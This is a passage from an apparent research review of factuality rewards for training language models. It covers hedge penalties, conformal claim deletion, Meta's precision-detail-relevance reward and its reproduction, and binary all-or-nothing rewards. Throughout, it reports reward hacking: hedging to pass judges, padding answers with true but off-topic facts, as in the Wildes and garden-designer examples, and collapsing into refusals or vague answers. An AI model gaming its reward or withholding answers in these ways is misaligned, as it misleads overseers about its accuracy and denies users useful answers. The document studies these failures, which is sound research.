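For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a single score out of ten from the same judge. The instructions asked the judge to consider coverage as well as accuracy, but this was evidently not enough when it had to combine everything into one number, because the captions still became much shorter and missed more. On a public captioning benchmark, the average score fell from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 67.9 when the judge saw a reference caption, and to 65.8 when it didn't. The claim-by-claim reward raised it to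 71.5.

Human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 of Gemini's labels. But missing facts were harder to judge than false claims. Gemini's counts correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts.

### A penalty for too many hedges

A caption that calls an awning "red or orange" hasn't omitted the awning, and a judge may hesitate to call the description false. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore instructs the judge to count a hedge as an error if the image clearly shows the answer, and to accept it if the image is ambiguous.

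The program adds a second safeguard after it computes the reward. It searches the caption for listed expressions such as "possibly", "appears", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and for alternatives such as two possible colors. It then adjusts the reward:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R \times \exp\big(-c \times \max(0,\; n_{\text{hedges}} - n_{\text{free}})\big), \qquad n_{\text{free}} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{words}}{90} \right\rfloor$$

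With $c = 0.1$, a 200-word caption can contain two hedges without losing any reward. With three hedges it keeps 0.905 of the reward, and with seven it keeps 0.607. The researchers chose this value of $c$ without tuning it.

Whether an extra hedge raises the expected reward depends on how doubtful the claim is. With five differences, a false claim lowers the reward by 0.10. If the reward would otherwise be 0.50, one hedge above the penalty-free limit lowers it by about 0.05. Assuming that the judge lets the hedge pass, it raises the expected reward only if the claim is no more than about 50% likely to be right. Within the penalty-free limit, a hedge that the judge lets pass raises the expected reward whenever there is any doubt.

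The trained model used 1.75 hedging expressions per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it, slightly under the 1.1 allowed before the penalty applies. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80, but these changes are too small to mean much on 160 images.

The researchers call hedging a common form of reward hacking and write that their safeguards reduced "some observed shortcuts". They don't report how often the model hedged before reinforcement learning, so the rate of 1.75 could be a habit it had picked up from Gemini's captions. The judge had instructions to penalize evasive hedges in both runs, so neither run shows what would happen without a safeguard. The result is good evidence that the penalty reduces hedging, but it only weakly supports the claim that the reward had encouraged it.

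A list of hedging expressions also can't detect other kinds of vagueness. "A brightly colored awning" contains no listed hedge but is less specific than "a red or orange awning". The judge might mark this as a missing detail, but only if it detects the difference from the reference. The number of hedges allowed without penalty also grows with length, so a model can add another by writing 90 more words.

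### How scorers treat hedged and subjective claims

Penalizing hedges makes sense only if hedged claims pass the check more easily. Scoring the same claims with and without "may" or "some" would test this directly. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor *ClaimDiff-RL* ran that test, and the evidence that hedging raises summaries' scores is mostly indirect.

The word "some" is the strongest example of vague wording that passes the check. A perfect checker passes "some" wherever it passes an exact number, and an NLI model may even score "some" higher, because such wording was common in the entailed examples in its training data.

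The effect of "may" is harder to predict because it depends on how the scorer works. If a summary says "The factory may have closed" and the source doesn't mention a closure, a strict checker should reject the sentence because nothing in the source supports even the possibility. A lenient checker might accept it because nothing in the source contradicts it. In a claim-by-claim metric, the splitting step could also drop "may" and leave the claim "The factory closed", in which case the hedge wouldn't affect the score.

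Human annotators don't agree on vague claims either. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies by PerplexityAI, a search-based system. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia, such as a journalist's praise for an actor. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled GPT-4's biographies themselves and counted subjective claims as correct.

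One of those biographies describes the athlete Roxana Diaz as "known for her speed, agility, and determination on the track". If annotators regard that description as subjective, it would probably fail under Min and colleagues' practice and pass under Mohri and Hashimoto's. If a scorer passes such statements, a model can add any number of them without lowering its score.

### Deleting doubtful claims on purpose

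Mohri and Hashimoto delete an answer's least certain claims in order to guarantee how often answers are correct. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 20%, and the method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same question. A claim's confidence score is the number of these answers that support it.
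3. People label the claims for a set of $n$ calibration questions as correct or incorrect. For each question, the program finds the lowest cutoff at which all the claims that remain are correct, and stay correct at every higher cutoff.
4. The program sorts the $n$ cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a readable answer.

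With 49 calibration questions and an error rate of 20%, the program picks the 40th-lowest cutoff. The guarantee follows from ranking the new question's own safe cutoff among the other 49. If all 50 questions come from the same source, the new cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 50 places, so the chance that it is no higher than the chosen cutoff is 40/50, or 80%.

An answer counts as correct only if every claim in it is correct, so the method can remove many correct claims to get rid of a single error that the model makes confidently. Suppose all five extra answers support a true claim, four support a false one, and three support another true one. Any cutoff that removes the false claim also removes the second true claim.

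Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, deleting around half of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting only a tenth produced a similar gain. The biographies needed more deletions because GPT-4 made far more errors in them.

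The edited biographies vary in how informative they are. Michael Valpy's lost the Canadian journalist's date and place of birth and his award nominations, but kept a useful account of his career. Roxana Diaz's was reduced to the statement that she has represented Venezuela in international competitions, including the World Championships, and no longer named her event. No claims remained about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, and the method returned a suggestion to use a search engine. This was unusual, as most biographies lost about half of their claims.

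The guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so obscure people could have much higher error rates than famous ones. With 25 calibration questions, the actual rate of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, depending on which questions were in the set. The guarantee also fails if the questions change. It would probably fail after further training too, because the calibration is based on the model's earlier answers.

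The correctness guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random. The program would have to set a higher cutoff and delete more true claims to reach the same 80%. The evidence that a method removes the right claims is therefore how much correct content it leaves, not a high rate of correct answers. This is why Mohri and Hashimoto plot the two together and compare their confidence scores with random ones.

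### Telling a calibrated hedge from an exploit

The same reasoning applies to words like "may" and "probably". Calibrated hedges reflect the writer's real uncertainty, so hedged claims are wrong more often than plain ones, by about as much as the wording suggests. One test is to strip the hedges from a model's output and check the bare claims. If 60% of the hedged claims are right and 95% of the others are, readers can use the hedges to decide which statements to verify. If both groups are right 95% of the time, readers learn nothing from the hedges, and the model may be using them to raise its score.

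Another test uses the same signal as the conformal method, agreement across repeated samples. A model that gives the same detail in all five extra answers probably has little uncertainty about it. If it starts hedging such details after training on a faithfulness reward, the reward is a likely cause.

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* assesses hedges by whether the image is clear, not by whether the model is sure. If a model can't tell red from orange, "red or orange" is a calibrated description, but the judge would still count it as an error when the image is clear. This penalty encourages the model to improve its perception where possible and guess otherwise. Summaries raise the same problem when the source is clear but the model has trouble understanding it.

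A reward can also be designed so that honest hedging scores best. Huang and colleagues' utility score, for example, gives 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a vaguer one and −1 for an unsupported one. If a detailed claim has probability $p$ of being right, stating it scores $2p - 1$ on average. Assuming that the vaguer form is certain to pass, stating the detail is better only when $p$ is above 0.8. If vague claims received the full point, the model would do best to be vague about everything that wasn't certain, whereas if they received nothing, it would do best to state any detail that was more likely right than wrong. A penalty based on the number of hedges has no such threshold, because it subtracts the same amount whether the hedged claim has a 50% chance of being right or is nearly certain.

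## Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance in long answers (2025), and an attempt to reproduce it

A model that answers from memory has no source passages to copy, but it can still avoid errors by writing true statements that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran into this problem at Meta when they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025). They had warned that a reward for precision would make answers less detailed. When they tested such a reward, the answers contained more correct claims than before, but a judge usually preferred the model's answers from before this training.

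Adding a small reward for relevance solved most of the problem. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training with about a tenth as many steps. Precision rose by only one to three points, and the answers lost detail.

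### Checking answers against the web

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 10 and 13 points lower on precision than comparable ordinary models. They suspected that developers had trained the models' reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and wanted to train it for factual accuracy instead.

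For this they needed a checker that works on any subject, so they chose VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed as a successor to FActScore and SAFE. Like them, it splits an answer into claims and checks each one, but it extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements about real events or states, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges whether up to ten results support it.

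Human annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and often split one fact into several overlapping claims. SAFE also removed claims irrelevant to the question, but Song and colleagues left this step out of VeriScore because it was slow and also removed claims worth checking. VeriScore therefore gives full credit to a true claim on any subject.

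It also favors well-documented facts. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported and only 3% contradicted. The results were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims unsupported, so a true but obscure fact can count against a model as much as a false one.

The original program took about two minutes to check an answer. At that speed, checking the main training run's roughly 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about three weeks. Chen and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

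### The three terms of the reward

If an answer makes $T$ claims and VeriScore finds $F$ of them supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \times \mathbb{1}[\,\text{the judge prefers this answer}\,]$$

An output that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets −1 instead.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. Such an answer, for example a refusal, scores 0 on this term.

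The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds about as much as going from 10 to 20. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling adds roughly 0.007 to the reward when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 0.07 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

The third term rewards relevance and general quality. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts. With $\mu = 0.1$, winning the comparison is worth as much as ten percentage points of precision.

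The paper's main model uses $\lambda = 0$, so its reward has no separate term for detail.

### Supervised tuning and length-matched pairs

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the original model write ten answers, with reasoning, to each of 3,000 questions, then trained it on the most precise answer to each. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

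Choosing answers by precision should reduce detail, but the prompt may also have contributed. It asked for as many specific details as possible, but included two worked examples in which the writer leaves out uncertain facts, such as the names of the teenagers who discovered a cave. A run trained on randomly chosen answers would have separated the two causes, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

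They then tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each question they picked the pair with the largest gap in precision. The gap had to exceed ten points, and the two answers had to be within 10% of each other in length. The length limit was meant to keep the model from learning simply to write less.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose a model's answer over the original model's.

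| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised tuning, then length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised tuning, then GRPO with relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training on length-matched pairs more than restored the lost detail, but the judge rated the resulting answers worse. A model that can't gain by writing less can still replace a doubtful claim about the subject with a safe claim about a related topic.

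Results on Factory, a set of especially hard questions, fit this explanation. The number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 16.4, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers 70% of the time. The training pairs came from the model's own answers and gave it no new knowledge about these subjects, so many of the extra claims were probably easier facts that didn't help answer the question.

### What each term changed

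Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with different combinations of the three terms.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
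| All three, low weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail has the lowest win rate, even though it does much better than the main model on precision and supported claims. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had raised both figures by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

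Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. This gain makes up most of the main model's 16.6-point lead in win rate over the model trained on length-matched pairs. GRPO with precision alone accounts for the other 5.7 points.

The relevance term could not offset a large reward for detail. With $\lambda = 0.1$, doubling the number of supported claims adds 0.07 to the reward, not much less than the 0.1 for winning the comparison. At this setting, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the original, and its win rate fell below 50%.

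The effect of the small detail reward is harder to explain. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The researchers used the corrected version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so training wouldn't have magnified such a small difference. They report only one run per setting, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

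Using GPT-4o for the final comparison makes it less likely that the main model had merely learned to score well with the judge used in training. But a win rate is weak evidence about coverage, because GPT-4o has no list of the facts an answer should contain. It isn't a check on accuracy either, since QwQ-32B won 68.0% of its comparisons with an ordinary Qwen model despite its lower precision. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings because they considered them too expensive.

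### Why answers grew under a precision reward

Chen and colleagues' precision-only run increased the number of supported claims from the original model's 23.5 to 30.0, although they had expected a precision reward to reduce detail. If the run started from the supervised model, as the main run did, the increase was from 17.5. The total number of claims fell from the original model's 45.6 to 40.1, but only because the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half.

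The 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. A perfect answer with one claim earns 1/2, or 0.50, while a perfect answer with 50 claims earns 50/51, or 0.98. Even an answer with ten claims, four of them wrong, earns 6/11, or 0.55, which is more than the perfect one-claim answer. Amatya and colleagues also point out that this term favors more claims at any given precision.

The effect fades quickly as answers get longer, however. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected reward if

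$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

Under plain precision, the threshold would be $F/T$. The extra 1 lowers it from 0.80 to 0.67 for an answer with four of five claims supported, but only from 0.70 to 0.68 for one with 28 of 40 supported. Going from 25 claims to 40 at a constant precision of 70% adds just 0.01 to the reward. The smoothing can therefore prevent a collapse to one-line answers, but it does little to explain an average of 30 supported claims.

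A supply of easy claims explains more, since padding raises precision even without the extra 1, as it does for biographies scored with FActScore. Adding about 12 safe claims to a typical answer from the supervised model would bring it to 30 supported claims and 68% precision, close to the precision-only run. Saying less is the best strategy only when a model has no safe claims left to add, and on an open question with no check on relevance, it can always add general facts about the field. This would also explain why the detail reward raised precision, since the same easy facts increase both detail and precision.

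Some of the added detail was useful, though. One published example asks about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model gave a false history full of dates and names, and an invented figure of more than 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model omitted that figure and added the correct street address. Its answer was more accurate, but longer than its content required, because it gave the address and the founding year twice each and included filler such as the remark that the hospital had adapted "to the needs of the city".

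### True facts about the wrong subject

The clearest example of the exploit comes from an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then offered to explain immigration law and listed many correct facts about it. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but only one of its facts was about Wildes.

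Amatya and colleagues found the same behavior when they trained a model with the precision term alone. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it replied that it had no information about him and described the profession instead. VeriScore extracted claims such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" and marked them as supported, so the answer scored 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and that answer scored 0.84.

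The relevance term was too small to reverse these scores. If the model had written about Suarez and won the comparison, it would still have needed more than 0.83 from the precision term to beat 0.93. In the reproduction, the untrained model's biographies were only about 35% precise. Admitting that it didn't know would have earned at most 0.1.

The term may have worked better in the original experiment because its training questions were easier to answer. The published samples include questions such as what a DNS resolver does or why some materials conduct electricity. A model knows many facts about such subjects, so it gains little precision by going off topic and risks losing the 0.1. On the hard Factory questions, the main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 but its win rate was only 47.1%, so the exploit may have survived where the model knew least.

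### The October 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual, including this one. They used the same Llama model, learning rate and number of answers per question, along with the released supervised data and most of the original reinforcement learning questions. But they ran 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model.

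The table compares each study's untrained and fully trained models on the two test sets for which the reproduction reports this comparison. Alpaca-Fact is a set of factual questions and instructions from users.

| Measure | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
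| Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, together about a tenth of the published gain. The average reward hardly moved during training, from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9.

These figures come from a run that left out the relevance term. The researchers repeated the training with the full reward, and the results on long answers differed by less than two points. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model in either run, so the runs can't show whether the relevance term would help in a full-length run.

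The results for each stage of the second run show when the detail disappeared. They differ slightly from the figures above because the researchers rescored the untrained model's answers on a slightly different set of questions.

| Stage | Precision, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 19.8 |
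| After supervised tuning | 35.3% | 10.3 | 61.6% | 17.1 |
| After 400 steps of GRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 17.6 |

Nearly all of the loss came from supervised tuning, as in the original study. But supervised tuning also raised precision by about ten points on both test sets in the original study, and it had no effect on precision in the reproduction. The short reinforcement learning run can't explain that difference, because it came after supervised tuning. Differences in measurement may be partly responsible, since the same untrained Llama scored about ten points higher on biographies in the reproduction than in the original study.

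On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, supervised tuning also reduced how often the model declined to answer, from 81% to 42%. Reinforcement learning left that rate almost unchanged. The final model answered 5.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 3.4% for the original model, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18.1% to 8.9%. One likely cause of the drop in refusals is that the tuning data consisted of the most precise answers, and a refusal would not be selected as the most precise because it contains no correct claims.

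### How much a 400-step run can show

In the reproduction, this reward did not produce quick gains with an adapter and a small budget, but a full run might still succeed. Improvement in reinforcement learning need not be proportional to the number of steps, and Amatya and colleagues say their result shows only what a tenth of the budget can achieve, not what the method can. They had predicted a much smaller gain before they evaluated the model.

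The learning rate may also have held the training back, because adapters usually need a higher rate than full training does and the researchers kept the original one. But Chen and colleagues report that answers lengthened sharply early in training, so some growth might have been visible within 400 steps. A longer run with the whole model would settle the question. Each study also trained its main model only once, so neither shows how much the results vary between runs.

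The evidence about irrelevant claims depends less on the training budget because it concerns how the reward scores an answer. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and found that the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. The trained model included at least one such claim in 36% of its biographies.

However, this doesn't show that training taught the model to add them, because the share was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that produced long answers. Counting only relevant claims as correct lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for the trained model and 7 for the original. On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered precision by 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the original. The true drops are probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the labels that marked a claim as irrelevant.

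A separate group, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), also found no large gains in precision. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained five models with a version of the reward as a comparison for their own method. Changes in precision ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.2. Their formula uses plain precision without the extra 1, and they don't give the weights of the other terms.

For the Llama model that Chen and colleagues had used, precision stayed at about 63%. Recall, scored by the number of supported claims, rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, but a simpler reward with no term for detail raised it to 81.0%. Luo and colleagues had also given the Llama models extra training to make them reason before answering, which may have caused the increase. The three Qwen models could already do this, and their recall changed by less than two points.

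## Rewards that give credit only when every claim is correct (2025)

Under a precision reward, a model can make up for a wrong claim by adding correct ones. An all-or-nothing reward rules this out by giving an answer 1 if nothing in it is wrong and 0 otherwise, but it strengthens the incentive to leave things out, because each extra claim puts the whole reward at risk. Of two groups that trained models this way in 2025, one used a KL penalty, and its model's biographies lost three quarters of their wrong claims and almost none of their correct ones. The other group used no KL penalty, and its models' answers about supplied documents lost around half of their correct claims.

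### Retrieval, checking and a binary verdict

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 reasoning models with four and eight billion parameters. (Tong Chen, the lead author, is not the Chen who led the Meta study.) Their binary retrieval-augmented reward works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers collected factual questions that people had put to OpenAI's chatbots. They searched Google using the chatbot's answer and stored up to ten web pages per question.
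2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to each question. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, answer and passages together. It returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty.

Checking the whole answer at once made training two to four times faster than checking each claim with VeriScore.

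The check is more lenient than requiring every claim to be correct, because a claim passes if the passages neither support nor contradict it. VeriScore would mark such a claim unsupported. The rule avoids penalizing true but obscure facts, but it accepts inventions that no web page contradicts. The checker's instructions also state that "Omitting information is not a factual error", so a one-line answer or "I don't know" can earn the full reward.

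### Why correct answers should keep their relative odds

The case for combining this reward with a KL penalty rests on the $\exp(R/\beta)$ formula for the best possible policy. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, the formula comes from setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, which gives

$$\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + c,$$

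where $\pi$ is the best policy, $\pi_0$ is the anchor model and the constant $c$ is the same for every answer. With a binary reward, $R/\beta$ is also the same for all answers that pass. If the anchor writes one error-free answer three times as often as another, so does the best policy. A continuous reward would shift the odds toward whichever answer scored slightly higher, perhaps because it contained more filler.

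The same reasoning explains how a model could learn to decline only when it should, even though declining earns as much as a correct answer. Suppose the anchor answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 35% of the time and declines the other 5%. Removing the wrong answers leaves 92% correct answers and 8% refusals. If the anchor answers a harder question correctly 2% of the time, answers wrongly 90% of the time and declines the other 8%, removing the wrong answers leaves 20% correct answers and 80% refusals.

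Longer answers become less common because they pass less often. In this example, the anchor produces answers of three lengths, and each claim has an independent chance of being correct.

| Claims in answer | Anchor's share | Best policy's share if each claim is 90% likely to be right | Best policy's share if each claim is 99% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 49% | 78% |
| 8 | 15% | 33% | 16% |
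| 3 | 5% | 18% | 6% |

The average answer shrinks from 17 claims to 13 in the first case and hardly changes in the second. So in theory, the reward should shorten answers mostly on subjects the model knows poorly.

### Why a weak penalty still shortened answers

Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the larger model and 0.003 for the smaller one. At these values $\exp(1/\beta)$ is about $10^{434}$ and $10^{145}$. Either factor would practically eliminate wrong answers, so the best policy should be almost identical under both. But in their comparison, the weaker penalty (0.001) produced very short, uninformative answers, while the stronger one (0.003) kept them informative. They probably ran this comparison on the smaller model, since the larger model's main run succeeded with the weaker penalty.

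*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Without a penalty for departing from the anchor, a policy that always writes the same safe sentence scores as well as one that keeps the anchor's full range of correct answers. A small penalty favors the more varied policy, but a real network can only approximate it, and among approximations the pass rate matters more than closeness to the anchor. In Dymetman's toy example, one policy differs from the ideal in 7% of its probability and passes 93% of the time. Another differs in 54% but passes 98% of the time, and it scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ is small enough. Short, generic answers are an easy way to raise the pass rate by those few percentage points.

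GRPO can add to this pressure. If seven of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of about +0.4, but if only one passes, its advantage is about +2.6. On a hard question, the only passing answer may be the vaguest one, and GRPO then reinforces it most strongly.

Rewarding refusals carries a similar risk. Amatya and colleagues tested a method called KnowRL, which gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the released learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage collapsed into refusals.

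### Results against a continuous reward

The table compares the eight-billion-parameter model before training with versions trained on the binary reward and on VeriScore. PopQA contains short questions about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The prompts for both included an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a comparison model's, with a correction for length.

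| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general ability tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper's abstract reports 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, but these are percentage-point drops. The relative drops are 62% and 43%.

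For long answers, the binary reward's lead in accuracy was small on this model and larger on the four-billion-parameter one. There, it cut the share of wrong claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore cut it to 46.9%. The two rewards differed more clearly on AlpacaEval. The VeriScore model had learned to write high-level, trivially true statements and irrelevant facts, much like the Meta model trained without a relevance term. Under the binary reward, such statements can't raise the score of an answer that contains an error.

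The researchers stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the general ability tests, including AlpacaEval. This rule favors good results on those tests, but the VeriScore model still lost 23% on AlpacaEval. Its training stopped after 1,000 steps instead of about 2,000, so further training might have reduced its errors more.

Chen and colleagues credit both the binary score and the practice of judging the answer as a whole. They tried three alternatives, and all of them lowered the quality of the model's answers:

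- Giving 1 when VeriScore was at least 0.5 left the reward sensitive to writing style.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the passages didn't contradict encouraged correct but less relevant statements.
- Having the same checker rate factuality from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

None of these required every claim to pass a separate check. An answer that is half wrong still meets the 0.5 threshold, so padding can still raise a weak answer to a passing score. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two features mattered more.

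### Whether the model lost facts

For biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 before training to 13.6 after, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Deleting claims at random until 13.6 remained would have left about four correct ones, so the model evidently dropped mostly incorrect claims.

These averages could still hide some losses, because they count a specific fact and a trivial one equally. The AlpacaEval results are somewhat reassuring, since the trained model's answers were shorter but won about as often, even without the length correction (59.4% before training and 59.3% after). The count could also miss inventions introduced with "may", because its instructions exclude speculation that no documentation reports.

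The evidence is stronger for short questions. The percentages below follow from the published error rates, refusal rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Outcome | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Declined | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

After training, the model gave slightly fewer correct answers, so the researchers also tested it without the option to decline. Its accuracy was then 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, both marginally higher than before training, which shows that training had not reduced its ability to answer correctly.

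Comparing the two tests gives a rough estimate of how many known answers the model withheld. On PopQA, the model declined 55% of the questions. Forcing it to answer raised accuracy by 2.6 points, so it would have been right on about one in 20 of the questions it declined. On GPQA it would have been right on about one in six, which is no better than guessing among four options. These estimates assume that the model answers the remaining questions equally well under both prompts.

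Luo and colleagues later used the binary reward as a baseline and found much smaller effects. Their score combines precision with the number of supported claims. It rose from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B and by 1.0 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by 0.9 for Qwen3-4B. A model that kept its correct claims and dropped most of its wrong ones should have improved considerably. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.6 points, but VeriScore training raised its score by almost as much. The two studies scored answers differently, and the rerun doesn't show why the effect on Qwen was so small.

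### A stricter check without the KL penalty

In a second test two months later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's reasoning model MiMo-7B (*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*). Their reward for long answers required the reference text to support every claim, so the whole answer failed if it included a claim the text didn't mention. They also removed the KL penalty.

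The table shows results on three tests. FACTS Grounding supplies a document with each question, while LongFact and the biographies rely on the model's memory. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that are correct.

| Test and model | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
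| FACTS Grounding, MiMo | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| LongFact, Qwen | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| LongFact, MiMo | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Biographies, Qwen | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Biographies, MiMo | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |

On biographies, the models had little relevant knowledge to begin with, and Qwen's answers even gained correct claims. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen's answers each lost about one wrong claim and three correct ones. A lack of knowledge can't explain the loss of correct claims, because the facts were in the document.

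Some of the deleted claims may have been unnecessary, but the 2026 study *From Refuse to Richness* suggests that others mattered. There a similar reward reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage of key points on FACTS Grounding, and Wang and colleagues found the same with their second model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its coverage fell from 65% to 47%, according to one judge. (The score gives more weight to essential points.)

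Refusals inflate the share of flawless answers because the 2025 study counts an answer with no claims as fully correct. Qwen's share of flawless biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but people who checked its output found that it had declined about 30% of the questions. Training on short questions had also rewarded refusals, at 0.1 compared with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models quickly learned to decline and only later began to answer more questions correctly. After training in which half of the prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", it never said so on unanswerable questions unless the prompt invited it to.

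### Three attempts to restore detail

Wang and colleagues observed that their models avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers, and they tried three countermeasures.

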